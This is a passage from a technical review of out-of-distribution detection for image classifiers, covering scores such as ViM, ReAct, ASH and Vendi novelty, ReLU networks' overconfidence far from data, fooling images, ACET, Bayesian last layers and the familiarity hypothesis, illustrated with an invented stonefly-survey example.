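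| Input | Features | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis (squared) | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained larva | (10, 7, 7, 2) | 0.909 | −10.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Leaf | (4, 1, 1, 2) | 0.909 | −4.1 | 28 | 5.9 |
| Stone | (10, 7, 7, 10) | 0.909 | −10.1 | 25 | 39.9 |
| Glare | (50, 35, 35, 10) | 1.000 | −50.0 | 817 | 0.0 |

ViM separates the leaf and the stone from the larva but misses the glare, because the glare's large logits offset its large residual. The ordinary Mahalanobis score detects the glare easily, but the rescaled version would miss it, because the feature vectors of the glare and the larva are identical once scaled to the same length.

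Wang and colleagues tested ViM on an ImageNet classifier with four collections of OOD images. ViM's average AUROC was 0.909, against 0.866 for the best earlier method. The residual alone detected textures well but was weaker on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They attribute this to the residual leaving out which class an input resembles, which matters when species differ only subtly.

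None of these scores can detect a new species whose photograph happens to produce the larva's own features.

### Editing the activations first

Another group of methods changes the features before computing the logits, and then usually applies the energy score. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed limit *b*:

*z̄*ᵢ = min(*z*ᵢ, *b*)

Capping feature values helps if unfamiliar inputs get their high logits from a few unusually large features. Suppose the logit for a class is the sum of ten features. A familiar larva has a value of 1 on all ten, while an unfamiliar leaf has 10 on one and 0 on the rest, so both get a logit of 10. Capping each feature at 2 leaves the larva's logit at 10 but lowers the leaf's to 2. If the leaf instead has a value of 2 on five features and 0 on the rest, its logit is also 10, and the cap doesn't lower it.

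ASH keeps only an input's largest features, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains:

*z̄*ᵢ = *s z*ᵢ if *z*ᵢ is among the largest features, and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is a scaling factor. The reasoning is that the largest features carry most of the evidence about the class, while the small ones are mostly noise. ASH cannot detect an unfamiliar input that differs from the larva only in those small features, because it sets them to zero in both.

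The justification for SCALE, a related method, assumes that features are larger on average for nominal inputs than for OOD inputs. The glare violates this assumption, and Pasarkar and Dieng note that it need not hold for transformers, a newer type of network. They found that SCALE beat their own method on a conventional image network but not across architectures. When they averaged results over one conventional network and two transformers trained on ImageNet, ASH did worse than plain softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.82.

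### Novelty as added diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng's own method measures how much an input would increase the diversity of each class. After rescaling all feature vectors *h* to length 1, it computes the matrix ρₖ, the average of *h hᵀ* over the training examples of class *k*. The diversity of the class is

*V*ₖ = 1 / Tr(ρₖ²),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This works as an effective number of distinct directions. It equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and 2 if they are split evenly between two perpendicular directions.

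The novelty of an input relative to class *k* is the increase in log *V*ₖ when the input joins the class. Suppose a class has 99 examples that all point in the same direction. Adding another one like them leaves the diversity at 1, while adding a perpendicular one raises it to 1.02, a novelty of 0.02. The Vendi novelty score combines these values over the most probable classes:

*A*(*x*) = Σₖ *N*ₖ *p*ₖ^γ Δₖ(*x*)

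Here Δₖ is the novelty, *N*ₖ the number of training examples in the class, *p*ₖ the softmax probability, and γ a setting that controls how much the most probable classes dominate. An optional term subtracts the input's novelty relative to the whole training set.

To save time, the method keeps only the main direction *u*ₖ of each class and its strength λₖ, the largest eigenvalue of ρₖ. For a large class, *N*ₖΔₖ is then approximately 2[1 − (*u*ₖ · *h*)²/λₖ]. The score therefore mostly measures how well an input lines up with the main directions of its most probable classes. It works only if unfamiliar inputs point in a different direction, so it misses the glare.

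Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the score reached an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.868 for a Mahalanobis method with rescaled features. It was 6 to 83 times faster, and it maintained its performance with one per cent of the training images. However, much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from weighting by class probability. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave the Mahalanobis method the same weighting, its average rose to 0.883, and it beat the Vendi score on one of the three networks. They chose the settings using images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the inputs a detector receives in use.

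### Choosing a score without OOD examples

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied whether the arrangement of a classifier's features can predict which out-of-distribution scores will work well with it. They measured neural collapse, the tendency of training to pull the features of each class towards a single point, spread those points evenly apart and align the class weights with them. Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better when collapse was stronger, while weaker collapse favoured scores based on gradients or on the directions the features occupy.

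They then trained a simple model on one type of network to predict a shortlist of good scores from eight measurements of collapse, and applied it to another type. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available score than any fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55–80%. But a user without OOD examples would have to guess which score on the shortlist is best.

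## Why can a classifier be most confident far from its data, and what lowers that confidence?

In the invented stonefly classifier, the patch of glare got a higher softmax confidence than the larva because its features were five times as large. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network normally behaves like this. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

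Several methods lower this confidence, and some are proven to do so for inputs extremely far from the training data. The same methods achieve much less on inputs that resemble the training data, such as an unknown stonefly that looks much like a known one.

### Following a straight line away from the data

A ReLU network alternates between a step that multiplies inputs by weights and adds constants, and the rectified linear unit, max(0, *t*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem covers most such networks, including those with convolutions and pooling. The argument has four steps.

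1. Each unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so they divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and each region is convex, meaning that it has flat sides and no dents.
2. Start at the origin, where every input value is zero, and move in a straight line through an input *x*. The points on this ray are *tx*, with *t* growing. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so the ray eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
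3. In that last region the logit of class *k* is *t*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the row of weights for class *k* and *a*ₖ is a constant. The gap between classes *j* and *k* is therefore *t*(*v*ⱼ − *v*ₖ) · *x* + *a*ⱼ − *a*ₖ, which grows in proportion to *t*.
4. The softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the gaps between the top class and each of the others. As the gaps grow, the confidence approaches 1.

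The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of weights in any region, because the gap between their scores would stay constant. It holds only for "almost any" input because, in a few exceptional directions, two different rows give the same product with *x*.

A network with one input *x* and one hidden unit, *z* = max(0, *x*), shows both the rule and the exception. The logit is 2*z* for species A and always 1 for species B. For positive *x*, the gap is 2*x* − 1, so the confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(2*x* − 1))). This is 0.73 at *x* = 1, 0.993 at *x* = 3, and within about six billionths of 1 at *x* = 10. If all the training larvae lie between 0 and 1, the network is far more confident at 10, where it has no data, than anywhere in its training range.

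For negative *x* the hidden unit is off, so the logits are 0 and 1 at any distance and the confidence in species B stays at 0.73. Both classes have zero weight in this region, which is the case the theorem excludes. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. With a temperature of 1,000, the example reaches a confidence of 0.993 at about *x* = 2,500 instead of 3. The energy score may or may not help, because the theorem concerns the gap between logits, not their level. With the logits 2*x* and 1, energy falls as *x* grows, so a distant input looks familiar. With −*x* and 1 − 3*x*, the gap is also 2*x* − 1, but both logits fall, so energy rises and a detector would flag the input.

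Some classifiers do become uncertain far away. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σᵢ *c*ₖᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

Far from every training example all the bumps are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and each of the *K* classes gets a probability near 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest training example satisfies

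*r*² ≥ (1/γ) log[*C* / log(1 + *K*ε)],

where *C* measures how much the weights *c* differ between classes. For two classes with γ = 1 and *C* = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities within 0.01 of one half. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to achieve something similar with neural networks.

### What the theorem leaves open for photographs

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so a photograph multiplied by 10 is no longer a valid image. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any valid image gets a confidence near 1.

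Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. So the problem also occurs among valid images, though the evidence for this is experimental.

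Foreign photographs that nobody has scaled or altered still tend to get lower confidence than nominal ones. The worst exceptions come from deliberate search.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program stored the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly made a random change to one of these images, and the result replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. All the pixel values stayed within the valid range.

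With a network trained on handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The search was harder with a network trained on ImageNet. When the program altered pixels independently, which gives images like television static, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to give regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

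Many of the patterns contain little beyond the features that distinguish a class from the others. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain the high confidence by how a classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes. The region assigned to a class can be much larger than the region where its examples lie, and an image deep inside the assigned region, far from any boundary, gets high confidence. The part of that region far from the examples is the open space that Scheirer and colleagues wanted classifiers not to assign to any class.

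For ImageNet, adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class lowered the classifier's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. For digits, 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining made no difference, even though the fooling class had grown to a quarter of the training set.

### A life detector that was certain about lifeless programs

Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, ran a similar search against a classifier that had to recognise life. Their examples came from Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves. A program of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, can take about 5.4 trillion forms. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of these can copy themselves, so Gupta and Adami knew the right answer for every possible input.

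They trained a small neural network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators. On held-out examples it was 99.97% accurate, with two errors in 7,236. They then started from a random or uniform sequence, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the program could replicate. After 150 queries, the average confidence over 1,560 runs was 100%, but none of the runs had found a real replicator.

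The search also fooled other types of classifier, including logistic regression and a transformer. A random forest was the hardest to fool. Its average confidence was 41% or 75%, depending on the starting sequences, and up to a quarter of the searches against it ended on real replicators.

Most of the fooling sequences were fairly close to real replicators, typically differing from the nearest one in three or four of the nine instructions, although Gupta and Adami present the result as a failure on out-of-distribution inputs. The network had learned roughly what replicators look like, but not the exact combinations of instructions that make one work. This may be because random non-replicators seldom come close to replicating, so its training data contained few near misses.

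The high confidence also depends on the search. When Gupta and Adami accepted every random change instead of only those that raised the confidence, the highest confidence in a run averaged just 19% to 29%. A space probe would not be searching for samples that fool its own classifier, but Adami still calls the likelihood of encountering such a sequence "substantial" (Universe Today, 2026), and the test results give him some support. The network classified two of 3,618 random non-replicators as replicators. At that rate, it would misclassify about three billion of all possible sequences, or some 80,000 for every real replicator. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors, but it shows how a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy on a balanced test can be wrong in almost all its detections when its target is rare.

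Gupta and Adami acknowledge that real instruments record chemical spectra instead of sequences, so their study can only suggest a vulnerability in the methods proposed for space missions.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues' own remedy is to train the classifier to be uncertain about noise. Mixing random noise images into the training data is not enough, because small alterations to the noise can bring the high confidence back. Their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image *Z* for the nearby image *u* with the highest confidence, and penalises the confidence there. The quantity to minimise is

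classification error + λ E[max log *p*ₘₐₓ(*u*)],

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the softmax confidence, E averages over noise images, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the maximum covers all *u* whose pixels differ from those of *Z* by at most 0.3.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, where ten classes make 0.1 the lowest possible confidence.

| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, ACET |
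|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.949 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |

ACET eliminates overconfidence on noise and greatly reduces it on house numbers, without lowering accuracy. It doesn't help with classrooms or with the other animals and objects in CIFAR-100, which most closely resemble the training photographs. Training with noise but without the search left confidence on altered noise at 0.985.

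ACET also gives no guarantee about distant inputs, because the trained model is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. With ACET, Hein and colleagues had to scale noise by a median factor of 45 to reach 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10, up from 8.1. For digits the factor rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Outlier exposure, which uses real outside images instead of noise, has the same limitation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure falls just outside the training data and then rises again farther away.

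### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues change the network so that the theorem's conclusion no longer holds for the known classes. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and computes its logit from the squares of the features:

ℓ₀ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *z*ᵢ² + *b*, with every *w*ᵢ above zero.

The extra class's logit grows with the squares of the features, while the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so it must overtake them if the features keep growing. Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence in a known class then does not approach 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they also proved that the extra class becomes the most probable class in almost every direction.

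The proof doesn't establish how far away this happens. Suppose the one-unit network above gets an extra class with the logit 0.1*z*² − 3. At *x* = 10, the logit is 20 for species A and 7 for the extra class, so the network still assigns almost all the probability to species A. The extra class's logit becomes the larger one at about *x* = 21, and at *x* = 30 it is 87, compared with 60 for species A. Training on a set of outside images determines *w* and *b*, and therefore where this crossover occurs.

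Rashid and colleagues also point out that some networks never had the extreme form of this problem. Layer normalisation rescales an input's activations to a standard size, which limits how large the logits computed after it can be. Batch normalisation, which uses averages from the training data, sets no such limit. Even when the logits are limited, confidence can still reach 99.995% if the gap between two classes' logits can reach 10.

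### Uncertain weights in the last layer

An ordinary network uses one fixed value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training labels almost as well. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports that only the last layer needs such a distribution.

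They obtain it with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights μ. Its covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the training loss. If changing a weight hardly affects the loss, the data say little about that weight and its variance is large. For two classes, the logit gap μ · *z* is replaced by approximately

*g*(*x*) = μ · *z* / √(1 + (π/8) *z*ᵀ Σ *z*),

where *z* is the feature vector. When the features grow, the top and the bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, so *g* levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that far from the data the confidence can't exceed

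σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λₘᵢₙ)),

where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a logit gap into a probability and λₘᵢₙ is the smallest variance that Σ gives to any direction.

In the one-unit example the weight is 2. The table treats it as uncertain and keeps the constant −1 fixed.

| *x* | Fixed weight | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
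| very far | 1.000 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The confidence now has a ceiling but still rises with distance, so a detector based on confidence would rank the input at 10 as more familiar than the one at 1. The method works better when unfamiliar inputs have features in directions where the training data leave the weights uncertain, since the variance there is larger. Users can also raise the variance they assume before training, but this lowers the confidence on nominal inputs too. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this variance using a validation set of nominal images and noise.

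The proof covers only two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method with more, using ordinary out-of-distribution images and noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000. All the figures are AUROCs, and the last column shows results for a network that ends in a Gaussian process.

| Training images | OOD inputs | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
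| CIFAR-10 | scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 | scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Digits | scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Digits | letters | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.944 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the classifiers fail almost completely on distant noise without the Bayesian last layer and succeed almost completely with it. On digits, the Bayesian last layer still fails, and average confidence on the noise is 99.9%. Making all the layers Bayesian worked much better on digits, with an AUROC of 0.973. The gains on ordinary out-of-distribution images are between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points.

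The method at least takes little computation and needs no retraining. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test images took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the best of the methods that treat all the layers. With two classes, the method also leaves every decision unchanged.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing an input with the training examples, and its uncertainty grows as the input becomes less similar to them. Networks that use one as their last layer are called distance-aware. They measure distance between features, so they will be as confident on a leaf as on a larva if the earlier layers give both the same features. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits the weights of the earlier layers, which helps keep the features of different inputs apart. Distances between features then match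 distances between images more closely, but distances between images can also mislead, as with the dog whose fur resembles a cat's.

The Gaussian process in Kristiadi and colleagues' test had no such limit on its earlier layers. It detected distant noise in every case, including the digits where the Bayesian last layer failed. But when trained on CIFAR-100, it detected house numbers much worse than an ordinary network did.

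A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar input, the average is less confident than its members. Suppose five ReLU networks each assign nearly 100% probability to one species for an input far from the training data. If three predict species A and two predict species B, the ensemble's confidence is about 60%, but if all five predict species A, it stays near 100%, so averaging doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data.

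Different networks often agree on images made to fool one of them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one ImageNet network, then gave them to a second that differed only in its starting weights. The two networks chose the same class for 64% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. When the researchers evolved images against the average of three networks with different designs, they still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

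### Does this uncertainty disappear with more data?

Bayesian networks and ensembles make it possible to split the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. If *p* is the list of class probabilities from one plausible set of weights, *H* is entropy and E averages over all plausible sets, then

*H*(E[*p*]) = E[*H*(*p*)] + *I*.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The term E[*H*(*p*)], called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The remaining term, *I*, is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree because the data are too limited to determine which weights are right.

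Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies larvae as *Calineuria* or *Doroneuria*. For a larva that could be either, both networks output (0.5, 0.5). For a leaf, one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, with a total uncertainty of 0.69. The larva's uncertainty is all aleatoric, so more training pictures would not remove it, while the leaf's is all epistemic. A detector that uses only the epistemic part would flag the leaf and accept the ambiguous larva, which softmax confidence cannot do.

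Li and colleagues object that this is uncertainty about which known class is right, not about where the input came from. As nominal data accumulate, fewer sets of weights remain plausible, and with unlimited data only one would be left. Epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every input, even though OOD inputs would be as common as before. Likewise, if more data reduce the variance in the one-unit example of the Bayesian last layer from 4 to 0.01, the ceiling on confidence rises from 0.83 to practically 1.

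They demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation like that of Kristiadi and colleagues. They trained a last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training images, the distribution over the weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the same classifier with fixed weights.

The objection is weaker for inputs that differ from nominal data in a way that nominal data never vary. If a feature is zero in every picture of a larva, the pictures don't constrain its weight, and a million more would leave that weight just as uncertain. A stone that activates the feature would still have high epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, if a Gaussian process's measure of similarity falls off quickly with distance, adding larvae with values near 0 hardly reduces its uncertainty at 10.

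An unknown stonefly whose features lie among those of species A has no such protection. With ten training specimens, some plausible classifiers may assign it to species B, and the disagreement could flag it as unfamiliar. With ten thousand, nearly all of them would wrongly assign it to species A, so it would no longer be flagged.

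## Do detectors recognise what is new, or only miss what is familiar?

A detector could flag an unknown stonefly because the picture contains something new, such as a horn on the head, or because it lacks the markings of the species the detector was trained on. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on a classifier's largest logit depend almost entirely on the absence of familiar features. If this is right, these detectors will accept a new species that has all the familiar markings and flag a familiar one whose markings are hidden.

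Their experiments support this explanation for new categories of object. Other work shows that a classifier's features often contain more information about unfamiliar inputs than the usual scores extract, but extracting it generally takes examples of those inputs.

### How a missing feature lowers a logit

Many of a network's features are positive when a certain pattern appears in the picture and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has learned five patterns typical of one stonefly species, and each pattern that appears adds 2 to that species' logit. A detector flags any picture whose largest logit is below 7.

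| Picture | Familiar patterns found | Largest logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained stonefly | 5 | 10 | accepted |
| Unknown mayfly | 2 | 4 | flagged |
| Unknown stonefly with all five patterns and a horn | 5 | 10 | accepted (missed alarm) |
| Trained stonefly, half hidden by a leaf | 2 | 4 | flagged (false alarm) |
| Trained stonefly beside an unknown mayfly | 5 | 10 | accepted (missed alarm) |

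The detector flags the mayfly, but no trait unique to mayflies contributes to the result. The horn has no effect either, because the network has no feature for it.

Real networks also have negative weights, so a new pattern could lower a logit by activating a feature that counts against the class. Dietterich and Guyer claim that this contributes little. They note that several groups had found shorter feature vectors for novel objects than for known ones. In their own network, trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of known classes activated about ten features above 1, while pictures of the other four classes activated about six. Training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters, and most of the novel pictures stayed near the centre of the feature space.

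### Blurring the object

To find out which features lower the logit, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that comes with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight categories, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven others, including buses, cats and sofas. They also made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. For feature *j* and known class *k*, they averaged the effect of the blurring over the *N*ₖ pictures of that class:

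OO(*j*, *k*) = (1/*N*ₖ) Σᵢ (*z*ᵢⱼ − *z̃*ᵢⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the feature's activation on picture *i* and *z̃*ᵢⱼ is its activation on the blurred copy. A feature that scores above 0.02 responds to the presence of a detail on the object, while one that scores below −0.02 responds to the detail's absence, because its activation rises when the detail disappears. Features near zero depend mainly on the background, or on the object's outline, which the blurring leaves intact.

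The table shows the results for the novel photograph with the lowest maximum logit. The last column shows how much each type of feature lowered the logit, compared with its average contribution on known pictures of the class.

| The feature responds to | Weight for the class | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| presence of object detail | positive | 6.23 |
| absence of object detail | negative | 1.11 |
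| presence of object detail | negative | 0.13 |
| absence of object detail | positive | 0.05 |

The top two rows show the effects of missing familiar detail, which make up 98% of the total. Something new would lower the logit through detail that counts against the class, and such detail makes up less than 2%. This photograph is an extreme case, but across all 857 novel photographs the features in the top row accounted for virtually all the variation in the score. In the novel photographs that the detector scored as most familiar, these features were more active than in an average known photograph.

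Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by their response to known objects, so a feature that responds only to novel ones would count as neutral and drop out of the table. The count of active features avoids this problem because it includes features of every kind, and it is also lower for novel objects.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of the hypothesis, using AUROC to measure detection. The first was that the maximum logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. A logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its class, while the Mahalanobis method measures distance the same way for every class and so includes features irrelevant to the class in question.

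| Data | Known and novel classes | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet) | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

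The prediction held on every data set. But the Mahalanobis distance could also do badly because most directions in feature space are useless for a given detection task, whether the useful ones reflect something missing or something new.

They also predicted that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. This confirms a weakness of the detector but is only weak evidence for the explanation, because an object-shaped blur is itself new to the network, and a detector that recognises novelty might have flagged it too.

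The third prediction was that training on extra labelled classes would help, because the network would learn more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits for the ten known classes. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. They also made many features more specialised. Most features in the first network were active on 30–50% of the known pictures, while the second network had more features that were rarely active, including five active on 2% or less.

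The 80 extra classes came from the same collection as the novel ones, so the network had probably trained on close relatives of the objects it had to reject. Even so, novel pictures activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588 on the better network. The result suggests that a network for a stonefly survey could benefit from training on labelled mayflies and caddisflies too, even if the survey doesn't need to count them.

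### Where a detector of missing familiarity should fail

The last picture in the stonefly table shows a species the model was trained on beside an unknown one. Dietterich and Guyer predict, but did not test, that the novel object would go undetected because the familiar one activates all its usual features and keeps the maximum logit high. They suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, which works only if the program that locates objects also finds unfamiliar ones. They therefore propose research on detectors of generic "interesting image content", so that a region with plenty of content but few familiar features could raise an alarm.

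They also predict that tampering will work easily, because an attacker can hide a novel object by raising the logit of only one class. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, such as the orange and blue "starfish", fit this explanation.

Classifiers tend to confuse an unknown category, such as an unknown species, with a similar one they were trained on, and they do so with high confidence even when nobody has tampered with the input. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

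Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning features from data without the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes. Afterwards, the kittens were almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### How much the features contain

A detector can miss a novel object because its network lacks the features to represent it, or because its anomaly score is poor even though the features are adequate. A better score helps only in the second case. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, separated these causes by building detectors with information that no real user would have.

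1. He trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as aliens, and measured how well the maximum logit detected them.
2. He kept the same features but trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on examples labelled "known" or "alien". These examples included the very classes it would have to detect.
3. He trained a new network on all ten classes and then a random forest on its features.

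He did the same with 80 known and 20 alien classes from CIFAR-100. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Trained with labelled aliens, same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Trained with labelled aliens, features from all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

Dietterich interprets the difference between the first two rows, 0.129 on CIFAR-10, as information that the features contain but the score does not extract, and the remaining 0.082 as information in the images that the features lack. On CIFAR-100 the two differences are 0.072 and 0.020.

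The bottom row is probably too favourable. Garrepalli describes training the all-class network on the test images as well, so part of its success may come from having memorised them. The middle row is only an estimate of what the features contain. On CIFAR-100, the score on the same features rose from 0.789 to 0.803 with a random forest that learned the 80 known classes separately and the aliens as one more class.

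Even with every class in training, detection on CIFAR-100 was still far from perfect. Garrepalli suggests that when there are more known classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features may overwhelm the new ones. His classifiers were also weak: they correctly classified only about 56% of the known CIFAR-100 images, compared with 86% on CIFAR-10.

General-purpose anomaly detectors could not extract this information. On the CIFAR-10 features, isolation forest reached an AUROC of 0.593 and LOF reached 0.443, which is worse than guessing. The arrangement that Dietterich and Guyer found may explain this, since a method that looks for outlying points will do badly if the aliens gather near the centre.

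Adding information to the features did not help much either. Garrepalli also trained a network to both classify and reconstruct each image. With labelled aliens, detection on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but detection using the maximum logit rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. Dietterich cautions that even these gains may be overstated, because the weight given to reconstruction was chosen using labelled test data.

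Garrepalli concludes that research should concentrate on better scores. But the random forest learned from examples of the aliens which combination of features distinguishes them. His comparison does not show that anyone could find that combination from nominal data alone.

### Distances in the wrong directions

Li and colleagues argue that detectors cannot, in general, recognise what is new. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from the training features, and an output score measures how uncertain the classifier is between known labels. Neither score is the probability that the input came from a different process from the training data. They test for cases where this difference matters.

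In the simplest experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Dogs also have any feature that separates cats from vehicles, such as fur, and nothing in the training rewards features that separate cats from dogs. The features of the dogs almost completely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537.

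Three categories are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with four networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The OOD images were textures, iNaturalist photos of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures in other, non-overlapping categories from ImageNet's larger parent collection. Like Garrepalli, they estimated the best possible result by training a classifier on labelled features from both nominal and OOD images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from the nominal images.

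Their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any method using those features is too strong, because their classifier was linear and so could separate the two groups only with a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better. The measurement does show that the information is not easily available.

They attribute much of the remaining error to irrelevant directions in feature space. To measure this, they applied PCA to the nominal and OOD features together and kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

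The best directions depended on the OOD set. With one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. In the stream survey, the features that best separate stones from larvae may be useless for recognising an unknown mayfly.

### Ambiguous pictures and confident mistakes

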